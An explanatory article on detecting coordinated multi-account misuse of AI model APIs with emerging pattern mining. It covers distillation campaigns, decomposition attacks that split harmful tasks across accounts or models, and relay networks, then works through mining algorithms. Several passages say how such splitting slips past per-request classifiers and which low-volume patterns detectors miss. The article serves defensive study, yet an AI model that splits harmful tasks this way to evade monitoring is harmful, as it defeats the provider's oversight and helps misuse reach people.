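# Emerging pattern mining between time windows for detecting coordinated multi-account misuse of AI model APIs

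## How is misuse spread over many accounts, and what can the provider see?

Emerging pattern mining compares two sets of records to find combinations of features that are much more common in one than in the other. A company that runs an AI model could use it to compare last week's traffic with earlier traffic in its own logs. Accounts working together on something harmful might then show up as a combination that used to be rare. How well this works depends heavily on how people spread misuse over accounts, because some methods leave much clearer traces than others.

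Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large language models on their own servers and sell access to them. Customers' programs send requests and receive the model's answers through an API (application programming interface). A request together with its answer is an exchange. The provider logs each request under an account, which may represent one person, many people, or part of what one organisation does, so treating each account as a person leads to mistakes. The person or organisation that controls one or more accounts is the operator. The provider rarely observes the operator directly and must infer who it is from an email address, a payment method, network addresses and the requests themselves. When an operator carries out misuse through several accounts, the combined activity is a campaign, and the accounts that take part are colluding accounts.

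A single account can have many unrelated users, as in a case described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Someone had used one account to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's investigators found that the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the company's model, Claude, in a matter of days. One of those customers had spent about an hour on the application. A profile of the account as a whole would have averaged that customer's behavior with everyone else's.

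### Why checking one request at a time misses the sum

The usual automated safeguard is a classifier that scores a single request or conversation for suspicion and blocks it if the score is above some threshold. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) calls such monitors "structurally blind" to misuse that is visible only in aggregate. Suppose a harmful task needs five parts, A to E, and ordinary customers also request each part for legitimate reasons. The classifier gives the same score to everyone who asks for A in the same way, so a threshold low enough to block A would block the ordinary customers too. A more accurate classifier would not help either, because A really is acceptable. The evidence of misuse is that somebody is collecting all five parts, and the classifier does not receive that information.

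Checking exchanges one at a time can miss harm even when nobody has split up a task. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users, sending roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed the deception or the money-making.

Two papers from mid-2024 supplied the early evidence that dividing a task works. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, took multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model then tried to get the answers out of a larger, filtered model, either through innocuous sub-questions or through a jailbreak, meaning a prompt built to get past refusals. Their measure of success, "impermissible information leakage",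 is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the attacking model assigns to the correct answer before and after the exchange. With natural logarithms, an attacker that moves from 0.25 to 0.9 scores about 1.15, and one that learns nothing scores zero.

On the biology questions, sub-questions leaked 0.95 on average against 0.43 for the jailbreak with one attacking model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another. They also set off the filter less often, with 0.34 flags per attack against 1.15 for the first model and 0.03 against 0.13 for the second. On chemistry the advantage was statistically clear for only one of the two models. A single attacker asked everything and the experiment did not include accounts, but each sub-question was self-contained, so the attacker could have sent each one from a different account. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that defences which cap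 this kind of leakage must reduce usefulness to some degree, which is a mathematical statement of the difficulty with part A.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks between two models. A capable model that refuses harmful requests did the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model that was less likely to refuse did the rest. When the task was to write code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus.

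These are old models, and the percentages have little value today. The arrangement still makes detection hard, because the capable model's provider logs only the harmless part of the work. The rest may run on the attacker's own machine, and comparing accounts cannot reveal requests that never reached the provider. There is also evidence of this arrangement outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly disrupts actors who appear to use several AI models to achieve their aims.

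### Repeated campaigns

In a repeated campaign, all the accounts send similar requests. Most documented examples are cases of distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models. A competitor that covertly distills another company's model needs an enormous number of answers, and therefore many accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One typical prompt told the model to act as an expert data analyst and to ground its insights in real data and complete reasoning. Plenty of honest customters might write that prompt, but Anthropic says the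 campaign was recognisable because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. DeepSeek's accounts also showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot's were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of several different types.

The largest campaign that Anthropic has measured left an even plainer trace. The operators' software inserted the same prompt into each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Anthropic attributes the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, and counts over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The total number of accounts over the three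 months was higher, since the first of the campaign's two main pools alone held nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the other one.

After a ban, new account names appear in the log, but a prompt that the software adds to every request carries over to the new accounts. This is close to the best case for comparing recent traffic with past traffic, because the method looks for changes such as a template that no account used in March and thousands used in May.

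Legitimate uses, such as a company script or a class assignment, can also put one template into many accounts at once. And campaigns shift when ordinary traffic does. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Honest customers move to new models too, so the campaign's sharpest shift coincided with a shift in ordinary traffic.

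Other providers face these attacks too. Lawfare notes that Google cited one involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Providers seem to be getting better at limiting these campaigns. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that the company's new methods reduce the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

### Split tasks

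In the reverse arrangement, a split task (called a "decomposition attack" in the literature), each account requests a different part of one task. One account asks for part A, another for part B, and so on to E, and the operator assembles the answers where the provider cannot see. No two accounts need to send similar requests. Each of the five requests resembles ordinary use, and the harm comes from combining the answers. If thousands of customers already ask for each part, five more requests will not noticeably change how often any part is requested. Other traces may remain, such as accounts opened at about the same time, a common subject or target, a shared payment card, and the way the parts complete one another.

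Each exchange in distillation is one more training example, so the operator could swap it for another without loss. This differs from splitting a task into parts, where no part can replace another.

The clearest documented case of one task divided among accounts is small. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one incremental improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. OpenAI doesn't give the number of accounts. It credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain whether that process compared accounts or caught suspicious conversations individually. The latter is quite possible, because not every conversation was innocuous; one was about changing the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus program. The conversations also concerned the same software,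 so they probably shared more text than the simplified picture of parts A to E suggests. Brown and colleagues build their detector on a similar expectation, that the parts of an attack share features that come from its objective.

The best-known case of divided work is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the group's software broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to sub-agents, which are separate instances of the model with their own narrow instructions. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software outside the model tracked progress and combined the results across sessions, and the human operators claimed to be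 doing defensive security testing. The sustained activity, which reached thousands of requests at its peak and several per second, eventually triggered detection.

Brown and colleagues use this operation to motivate their work on attacks spread over user accounts. Anthropic's report supports a narrower claim, that the work was divided among sub-agents and sessions. It mentions that the company banned several accounts over ten days, but it does not describe which account did what. If all the sessions belong to one account, the provider can detect the divided work by reading that account's sessions together, and does not need a method for finding groups of accounts with no known link.

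Only one case of a task split among accounts is well documented, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is. Split tasks may be rare, since jailbreaks and unguarded models take less work. Or they may be common and providers seldom notice them. Published cases include only misuse that somebody caught, so the form that leaves the faintest trace should be the most under-represented.

### Relays

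A relay is a service that forwards many real people's requests through accounts it controls. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sell access to American models there. Nobody seems to have a firm figure for the size of this trade. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives that number in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary.

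Anthropic found that in one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers to customers who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. The requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges as training material. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users.

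Relayed prompts come from many different people, so they vary widely and their wording reveals little. Unrelated subjects and languages under a single account, batches of new accounts that share network addresses, and accounts that appear and disappear together should be more revealing. Consistent with this, Anthropic says it uses metadata and irregular activity to look for proxy networks, then attributes the traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts individually.

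Relays also make evidence of other kinds of misuse harder to interpret. In February Anthropic reported a single network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In such a network the relay operates all the accounts, but several organisations use them for different purposes. A group of accounts that a detector correctly identifies as connected may therefore contain a misuse campaign, a lot of harmless work by people in countries the provider doesn't serve, or both.

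These forms of misuse can also overlap. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi replayed users' sessions with its own MiMo models through Claude, only to generate training data. The content was as varied as a relay's, but the purpose was distillation. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors who had logged the exchanges of people using Claude through intermediaries. Those people wanted the answers to their requests, and the misuse was the later sale of the transcripts, which did not appear in the provider's logs.

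### How conspicuous is one account?

Dividing the volumes in Anthropic's September report by the numbers of accounts gives a rough idea of how heavily each account was used. The table includes a campaign by Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China) that rotated through 273 accounts.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day | What the accounts carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 | varied tasks with one fixed prompt |
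| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 | captured reasoning, sent back for cleaning |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | about 13 | replayed sessions of Xiaomi's users |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 | live requests from Moonshot's customers |

The averages assume that every account was active throughout, which is doubtful where operators rotate accounts, and some accounts will also have carried other traffic. Still, even 860 requests a day would not be unusual for a business with a product built on the API, and six a day is fewer than many individuals send. A volume limit per account would have to be impractically low to catch the Moonshot network, so the useful evidence there is the number of accounts and what connects them.

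### What never reaches one provider's logs

A joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), covers the same activity across several providers. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. WaterISAC's notice of nearly the same title (2026) lists the advisory as AA26-251A, dated 8 September. According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and deliberately spread their operations across providers, platforms and routes so that no single point of detection is enough.

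The advisory's recommendations partly reflect this. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for anomalous prompts, accounts and networks, especially new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. This advice is sensible against heavy users such as Alibaba's pool, but probably of little use against accounts that send six requests a day. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that resell several models through one interface. Some aggregators automatically obscure who the user is, and developers in the six companies share premium subscriptions, so the account-level data can be poor.

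Zhipu's work on cyber capabilities shows why correlating activity across providers matters. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers got solutions to security challenges from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so each provider could see only part of the operation.

Sometimes a provider cannot review even the prompts sent to its own models. In another of Anthropic's cases, a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, some at military institutions, reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which means the content of requests is not available for later review. Anthropic found the platform because its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. For such traffic, a classifier that runs at the time of the request may be the only safeguard that can examine the text, since no prompts would be available for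 a later comparison between months.

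## What is an emerging pattern, and how is it found?

A provider that keeps its logs must put those from both periods into the same simple form before comparing them. Emerging pattern mining uses records, each covering one unit of activity, such as everything one account did in a week. A record consists of items, which are yes-or-no features, such as whether the account used a certain tool or sent prompts built on a certain template. To turn a quantity into items, the analyst divides its range into intervals, such as "between 100 and 1,000 requests".

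An itemset is any set of items, and most authors use "itemset" and "pattern" interchangeably. A record contains an itemset if it has every item in the set. The support of an itemset in a window is the share of that window's records that contain it. If 2,000 of last week's 100,000 records have both item a and item b, the support of {a,b} for that week is 2%.

The central measure is the growth rate:

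growth rate of X = (support of X in the recent window) / (support of X in the baseline).

Because the growth rate divides shares instead of counts, it can compare windows of different sizes. Suppose the baseline covers four weeks and 400,000 records, and last week has 100,000 records. If X appears in 2,000 records in each window, its count is the same, but its support has risen from 0.5% to 2%, a growth rate of 4.

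When an itemset never occurs in the baseline, Fan and Ramamohanarao (2003), in *Efficiently Mining Interesting Emerging Patterns*, set its growth rate to infinity if it occurs at least once in the recent window, and to zero if it doesn't occur there either. An emerging pattern is an itemset whose growth rate reaches a threshold that the analyst chooses, which must be above 1. An itemset with an infinite growth rate is called a jumping emerging pattern, or jumping pattern for short.

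A jumping pattern's infinite growth rate is often very weak evidence, because one record is enough to create it. Suppose a single account last week had 20 items, one of which nobody had ever used before. Every combination that includes the new item is a jumping pattern, so that account alone produces 2¹⁹, or 524,288, of them. The definition also excludes any pattern with even one earlier record, so a template that 3,000 accounts took up last week does not qualify if one developer tried it in March. *An overview of emerging pattern mining in supervised descriptive rule discovery* (García-Vico, Carmona and colleagues, 2018) describes noise-tolerant patterns, which only have to stay below a low frequency threshold in the baseline and above a much higher one in the recent window. That definition is probably more useful for a provider with millions of past records.

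Dong and Li (1999) introduced emerging patterns in *Efficient Mining of Emerging Patterns* to capture both trends in time-stamped databases and contrasts between classes of data. However, Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb (2009), in *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery*, found that most of the work after 1999 used the patterns to build classifiers, and that the main applications were in bioinformatics. The algorithms below have therefore been tested much more on problems such as separating edible from poisonous mushrooms than on traffic that changes from week to week. The same arithmetic applies to time windows, with the recent window and the baseline replacing the two classes.

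### Why the search is hard

Computing the growth rate of every itemset becomes impractical as the number of items grows, because 30 items form more than a billion itemsets and 100 items form about 10³⁰.

Programs that look for frequent itemsets avoid most of this work because adding an item to a set can never raise its support. Every record that contains the larger set also contains the smaller one. *SCR-Apriori for Mining 'Sets of Contrasting Rules'* (Aleksandrova and Chertov, 2019) describes how Apriori, a popular algorithm for finding frequent itemsets, uses this property. Apriori counts single items and discards the rare ones, then forms pairs only from the remaining items, triples only from the pairs that are frequent enough, and so on. If {a,b} is too rare, the program never has to look at {a,b,c} or any other set that includes {a,b}.

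Growth rates give no such guarantee. Suppose items a and b each have a support of 40% in both windows. Each has a growth rate of 1, so a program that discarded unpromising items would drop them both. But the support of the pair {a,b} may have risen from 2% to 20%, a growth rate of 10. Checking each item separately would miss this change in how often they occur together.

Adding more items can raise or lower the growth rate. If {a,b,c} has a support of 1% in both windows, its growth rate is back at 1. If {a,b,c,d} occurs in 0.5% of recent records and in no baseline records, its growth rate is infinite. From {a} to {a,b,c,d}, the growth rate goes from 1 to 10, back to 1, and then to infinity, so the program could not have used any intermediate value to decide whether to continue.

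This also happens in real data. García-Vico and colleagues give an example from a standard mushroom data set, where the combination of no odour, broad gills and one ring describes 63.9% of the edible mushrooms and none of the poisonous ones, although none of the three features is an emerging pattern by itself. Li and Yang (2007), in *Strong Compound-Risk Factors*, note that finding even the smallest jumping patterns is MAX NP-hard, so in practice nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every data set.

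As an itemset grows, its growth rate can rise or fall, but its support in the recent window never rises. The analyst can therefore set a minimum support for that window and discard any itemset below it, along with every larger set that contains it. Nearly all practical algorithms do this. They miss every pattern below the minimum, which could be a serious loss for a provider. Dong and Li counted 0.5% among the small thresholds at which the number of candidates usually becomes too large. If a provider had a million active accounts and one record for each, 0.5% would be 5,000 accounts. Even the Alibaba campaign, with about 3,500 accounts at its peak, would have fallen below that minimum. A provider would therefore need minimum supports far below those in most of this literature. Faster computers make lower minimums more practical, but lowering the minimum also multiplies the number of itemsets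 that qualify.

### The border method

Dong and Li used borders to avoid listing the patterns one by one. Many large families of itemsets consist of everything that lies between certain smallest members and certain largest ones. A border is a pair of lists, one of the smallest members and one of the largest.

Li, Ramamohanarao and Dong (2000) proved in *The Space of Jumping Emerging Patterns and Its Incremental Maintenance* that jumping patterns always form a family of this kind. If X and Z are jumping patterns, any itemset Y that contains X and is contained in Z is also a jumping pattern. No baseline record contains X, so none can contain Y, which includes every item in X. Some recent record contains Z, and that record must also contain Y.

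To find the border, the program first finds the largest itemsets in each window, meaning those that would no longer occur if any item were added. Suppose the recent window has one, {a,b,c}, and the baseline has two, {a,b} and {c}. Every itemset that occurs in the baseline is a subset of {a,b} or {c}, so an itemset is new if it is a subset of {a,b,c} but not of either baseline set.

A new itemset must contain an item that {a,b} lacks, and the only candidate is c. It must also contain an item that {c} lacks, which can be a or b. Choosing one item to meet each requirement gives {a,c} and {b,c}, the smallest new itemsets. The program stores these at the lower end of the border and the largest new itemset, {a,b,c}, at the upper end. This can be checked by listing the seven non-empty subsets of {a,b,c}. Four of them, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a,b}, were already in the baseline, which leaves {a,c}, {b,c}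 and {a,b,c}.

Sometimes one item meets several requirements. If the baseline's largest sets had been {a} and {b}, a new itemset would have needed to contain b or c, and also a or c. Item c alone satisfies both. The program would have kept {c} and {a,b} as the smallest new itemsets, and dropped {a,c} and {b,c} because they contain {c}. When the recent window has several largest sets, the program repeats these steps for each one.

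The method extends to patterns with a finite growth rate by replacing "occurs" with "is frequent enough". Suppose the analyst sets a threshold of 15% for the recent window and 3% for the baseline. The program finds the largest itemsets that reach the threshold in each window and takes the difference as before. Every itemset it returns has a support of at least 15% now and less than 3% earlier, so its growth rate is above 5. The results include the pair that rose from 2% to 20%. They leave out an itemset that rose from 4% to 40%, a growth rate of 10, because 4% is above the baseline threshold. They also leave out one that rose from 1% to 12%, a growth rate of 12, because 12% is below the recent threshold. To find these, the analyst has to repeat the search with other thresholds.

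scikit-mine's *Source code for skmine.emerging.mbdldorber* is a free Python version of the method. Its defaults are a minimum support of 10% and a growth rate of 2, which the program converts into thresholds of 10% for one collection and 20% for the other. A provider that kept these defaults would miss any pattern that appeared in less than a fifth of its records.

A border takes far less space than a full list of the itemsets it represents. If the smallest member of a family is {a} and the largest has 40 items, those two itemsets represent about 550 billion. The mushroom data, with only 22 features per mushroom, contain up to 100 million jumping patterns.

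They are also easy to update, which matters when the recent window moves forward every day. Li, Ramamohanarao and Dong showed how to update them without repeating the whole computation. New records in the recent window can only add jumping patterns, and new baseline records can only remove them. In both cases the program computes a border for the new records alone and combines it with the old one. Their paper also covers deleting records, so a provider could drop the oldest day as it adds the latest.

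Borders do not include the support of each pattern, so an investigator who wants to know which of the 550 billion itemsets involves the most accounts has to go back to the data. Fan and Ramamohanarao criticised the method for this, and also because finding the largest frequent itemsets is slow. On one benchmark, a leading program of the time took more than three hours for that step alone, even with the minimum support set as high as 10%.

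### Searching with a tree

Most later algorithms first put the records into a tree. They sort the items of every record into the same order and enter each record as a path from the root, with one item per node. Records that begin with the same items share the beginning of their path. Each node stores two counts, one for each window.

An example from Fan and Ramamohanarao shows how the search works. If we treat their two classes as windows, the recent window has four records, {a,c,d,e}, {a}, {b,e} and {b,c,d,e}, and the baseline has four, {a,b}, {c,e}, {a,b,c,d} and {d,e}. Item c occurs in two records of each window, so its growth rate is 1. The program then counts the other items in the records that contain c. Item d appears there twice in the recent window and once in the baseline, so {c,d} has a growth rate of 2. Among the records with both c and d, item e appears twice in the recent window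 and never in the baseline, so {c,d,e} is a jumping pattern. The program found it by starting from c, which was equally frequent in both windows.

Starting from item b, the search reaches a jumping pattern in one step, since {b,e} occurs in two recent records and no earlier ones. It does not extend {b,e} further, because a larger set would also be a jumping pattern but could only describe the same records or fewer.

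The pair {b,d} occurs once in each window, so its growth rate is 1, the same as for b alone. Because adding d did not change the growth rate, Fan and Ramamohanarao's program skips every larger set that it would have reached through {b,d}. This rule made their program about ten times faster. On the same benchmark as before, at a minimum support of 3%, the program finished in under ten minutes, while an earlier method took about six hours. In their tests, the rule missed only patterns with very low support.

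The rule assumes that an item which makes no difference now will make none later, and this fails when only the complete combination has changed. If {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c} all keep a steady support while {a,b,c} rises from almost nothing to 1%, the program stops at {a,b} and never tests {a,b,c}. It is hard to say how often that happens in API traffic. But a provider looking for a few hundred accounts wants to keep patterns with very low support, so losses that do no harm to a mushroom classifier could matter here.

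A tree can also speed up the border method without missing any jumping patterns. In *Fast Algorithms for Mining Emerging Patterns*, Bailey, Manoukian and Ramamohanarao (2002) followed each branch until the baseline's count reached zero. They calculated a border only at that point, using just the baseline records that shared certain items with the branch. Their program was typically about five times faster than the original. It cut the time on the mushroom data from 138 seconds to 14, but was practically no faster on a set of thyroid records.

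The order of the items in the tree had a surprising effect on speed. Putting the most common items first gives the most compact tree and is the usual choice for finding frequent itemsets, but it was among the slowest orders for finding jumping patterns. The fastest order put the 30% of items with the highest ratio between the two classes first and sorted the rest by frequency.

### Cutting the results down

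A search that works well can still return far more patterns than anyone could read, most of them redundant. Suppose a campaign's software always sends the same template, in the same language, with the same answer-length setting. If no other account has any of these three items, the seven itemsets they form occur in exactly the same records. All seven then have the same support in each window and the same growth rate, so an investigator would receive seven alerts about the same activity.

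Li, Liu and Wong (2007), in *Mining Statistically Important Equivalence Classes and Delta-Discriminative Emerging Patterns*, dealt with this by grouping itemsets that occur in exactly the same records into an equivalence class. The largest itemset in a class is its closed pattern. The smallest ones, which would occur in more records if any item were removed, are its generators. For the campaign, the closed pattern is the set of all three items, and each single item is a generator. The 524,288 jumping patterns from one odd account also belong to a single class, because each occurs only in that account's record.

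Li and Yang preferred to report the generators because they considered the shortest description best. That makes sense for a classifier, which needs only a quick test. For someone investigating a group of accounts, the closed pattern is arguably better because it lists everything the accounts have in common, including details that might suggest an innocent explanation for the similarity.

Some repetition remains between classes. If {a,b,c} never occurs in the baseline, neither does {a,b,c,d}, and the larger set occurs in fewer recent records. Li, Liu and Wong call the larger set redundant and leave it out. They also relax the definition of a jumping pattern to allow one or two occurrences in the baseline, so that a single stray record no longer rules out a pattern that thousands of recent records support.

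Another way to shorten the list is to report only minimal emerging patterns, those with no smaller emerging pattern inside them, but this can hide the most useful result. Suppose the threshold is 5, item a has a growth rate of 5 because a new kind of customer has arrived, and {a,b} has a growth rate of 100 because of a campaign among those customers. The minimal list contains a and omits {a,b}. Fan and Ramamohanarao's criteria avoid this by keeping a larger itemset if it has enough support, its growth rate is higher than that of every smaller set inside it, and its distribution over the two sides differs significantly from those of the sets with one item fewer. The pair {a,b} would pass if enough accounts were involved.

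Instead of setting a growth threshold, the analyst can ask for a fixed number of patterns, k. *Contrast Pattern Mining* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2022) recommends this top-k search to users who want a given number of strong results. It might suit a provider whose staff can investigate 20 patterns a week, but it would return 20 patterns even in a week with no misuse.

### Ratio or difference

A change can also be measured by subtracting one support from the other instead of dividing. In the same year as Dong and Li's paper, Stephen Bay and Michael Pazzani proposed contrast sets, which they find with an algorithm called STUCCO. A later version of that work, *Detecting Group Differences* (Bay and Pazzani, 2001), defines a contrast set as a combination of features whose distribution differs meaningfully between groups. The groups may be different kinds of people or the same group over time,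 such as the first-year students of successive years. For two windows, the difference between the supports must be statistically significant and reach a minimum size, for example 5 percentage points. STUCCO also drops a larger itemset if its support is close to that of a smaller one it extends.

Li and Yang pointed out that the growth rate is what medical statisticians call relative risk, and that the difference in support is what they call the risk difference. In their example, an 11-year study of male doctors, 9.4% of the balding men and 6.7% of the others developed coronary heart disease, which gives a relative risk of 1.40 and a risk difference of 2.7 percentage points. Medicine also uses the odds ratio, but for rare patterns it is almost equal to the growth rate, so a provider would gain little by switching to it.

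The growth rate and the difference can rank the same patterns in opposite orders. Kralj Novak and colleagues compare a pattern that goes from 10% to 70% with one that goes from 1% to 10%. The first has the larger difference, at 60 percentage points against 9, but the second has the higher growth rate, at 10 against 7. The table adds a very rare pattern and a very common one, with 100,000 records in each window. The last column gives a compromise measure, which adds 10 to the baseline count before dividing.

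| Pattern | Baseline records | Recent records | Growth rate | Difference in support | Recent / (baseline + 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10,000 | 70,000 | 7 | 60 points | 7.0 |
| Q | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 9 points | 9.9 |
| R | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.019 points | 1.8 |
| S | 40,000 | 60,000 | 1.5 | 20 points | 1.5 |

The growth rate puts R first and S last. The difference puts P first, S second and R last.

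A ratio favours rare patterns partly because support cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much a common pattern can grow. An itemset with a baseline support of 40% cannot have a growth rate above 2.5, even if every recent record contains it. With a threshold of 10, no itemset with a baseline support above 10% can qualify. A rare pattern's growth rate is also very sensitive to individual records. If one more baseline record had contained R, its growth rate would have been 10 instead of 20. One more baseline record containing P would not have visibly changed P's growth rate.

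A difference has the opposite bias, because it can't exceed the support in the recent window. Suppose again that a provider has a million active accounts in each window, and that 3,500 of them now use a template that only 10 used before. The growth rate is 350, but the difference is only about 0.35 percentage points, far below any minimum that would make sense for students or shoppers. A minimum low enough to catch the campaign would also fill the results with ordinary shifts among common features. A drift from 40% to 41%, for example, is almost three times as large a difference.

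For misuse that involves a small share of accounts, the ratio is therefore the better starting point, but it needs some protection against patterns like R. The simplest is a minimum number of recent records, and another is a significance test. The measure in the table's last column comes from a related field called subgroup discovery. Kralj Novak and colleagues show that it ranks patterns exactly as the growth rate does when nothing is added to the baseline count, and that adding a positive number shifts the ranking towards more general patterns. With 10 added, Q comes first and R falls to third place. The growth rate is infinite for any pattern found only in recent records, but with 10 added, such a pattern scores 0.3 if three recent records contain it and 300 if 3,000 do. *A Tree-Based Contrast Set-Mining Approach to Detecting Group Differences* instead combines the ratio, the difference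 and statistical significance in one definition.

The growth rate also determines what share of the records containing a pattern are from the recent window. If the windows are of equal size and the growth rate is 10, that share is 10 out of 11, or 91%. Data miners call this share the confidence of the rule "if a record has this pattern, it is recent". Aleksandrova and Chertov note that because one number determines the other, analysts can find emerging patterns with existing software for mining such rules. The 91% is only the chance that a matching record is recent, and it would be just as high if the pattern came from a popular new product instead of a campaign.

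### When the order matters

An itemset has no order, so {a,b} covers accounts that did a and b in either order. Suppose 30% of accounts did both in each window. In the baseline window, 25% did a first and 5% did b first, while in the recent window, 5% did a first and 25% did b first. The itemset {a,b} has a growth rate of 1, but the sequence "b, then a" has a growth rate of 5.

Contrast sequential patterns capture this kind of change. Each record becomes an ordered list of events, and the support of a sequence is the share of records in which its events occur in the right order. Other events may come in between, and Chen and colleagues describe methods that limit how many. With a maximum gap of one, "a, x, b" counts as "a, then b", but "a, x, y, b" does not. A strict limit misses accounts that do other work between the steps, while a loose one counts unrelated events.

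Sequences also make the search larger. With 100 kinds of event, there are 161,700 possible sets of three different events, but 970,200 possible sequences of them. The extra computation may be worthwhile for agents that carry out a procedure, where scanning a network before writing code may mean something different from scanning it afterwards. Order adds very little for a campaign that puts the same template into every request.

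## How would API logs become windows, records and items?

A provider's log is a list of requests, each with a time, an account, a model name and some text. To mine it for emerging patterns, an analyst has to decide what to count as one record, which features to turn into items, and which earlier weeks to use as the baseline. Poor choices can produce a pattern when nobody's behavior has changed, or hide one that a campaign has left.

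### What counts as one record?

The simplest record is a single request. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares batches of 1,500 requests with earlier traffic. A batch may come from one account, a group of accounts or the provider's whole traffic, so the analyst doesn't need a hypothesis about who sent which requests.

If each request is a record, one busy customer can create a pattern alone. Suppose 100,000 accounts send 10 million requests in a week. A company launches a product that sends 100,000 requests built on one new template, which is 1% of all records. Fifty colluding accounts each send six requests a day, about the same rate as accounts in the Moonshot network. Together they send 2,100 requests, or 0.021% of the total. If each account is a record instead, the company contributes one record and the campaign contributes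 fifty.

The number of requests also depends on how software divides up work. A twenty-turn conversation usually reaches the API as twenty requests, each repeating the earlier turns. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many smaller calls. Anthropic's classifier labels those calls as distinct tasks, so coding grew as a share of API traffic while spreading over many task categories, according to *Learning curves* (2026), one of the company's Economic Index reports on how people use Claude. An update that made the agent split jobs more finely would raise request counts even if programmers asked for nothing new.

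A session, meaning one conversation or one agent's job, avoids some of this. It also keeps the steps of a procedure together, which matters if the analyst wants to know their order. But the steps end up in different sessions if an operator starts a new session for each one or if agent software gives each one to a sub-agent.

An account-week combines those sessions, covering everything one account did in a week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, uses this unit on public chat data, treating each scrambled IP address as an account and leaving out any with fewer than 10 queries in the week. Some minimum is sensible because one or two requests reveal little about an account, but it could also remove accounts that an operator uses briefly and abandons, as the ScopeCreep developer did.

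Account-weeks give a customer with ten requests the same weight as one with ten thousand. They also combine items from different people who share an account, such as a reseller's customers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an optional API feature that lets businesses supply profiles of their end customers. Honest businesses could use it to help the provider divide their traffic by customer, but a reseller that conceals its customers has no reason to use it.

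The largest record is a group of accounts linked by, for example, a shared payment card. If five accounts each request one part of a split task, only a linked group puts all five parts, A to E, in a single record. However, the grouping can be no better than the linkage, and a large company's accounts would merge into one record that contains almost every common item.

Whatever unit a record represents, it must cover the same length of time in both windows. An account with a 25% chance of using a tool in any given week has a 68% chance of using it at least once in four weeks. If baseline records covered a month and recent ones a week, nearly everything would seem to be used less in the recent window.

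### Sixty accounts among 100,000

For example, a provider might have 100,000 active accounts in the recent week and the same number in each of the four weeks before it. An analyst uses account-weeks as records and finds that a combination of three items has become more common.

| | Baseline, four weeks | Recent week |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Records with the pattern | 40 | 60 |
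| Support | 0.01% | 0.06% |

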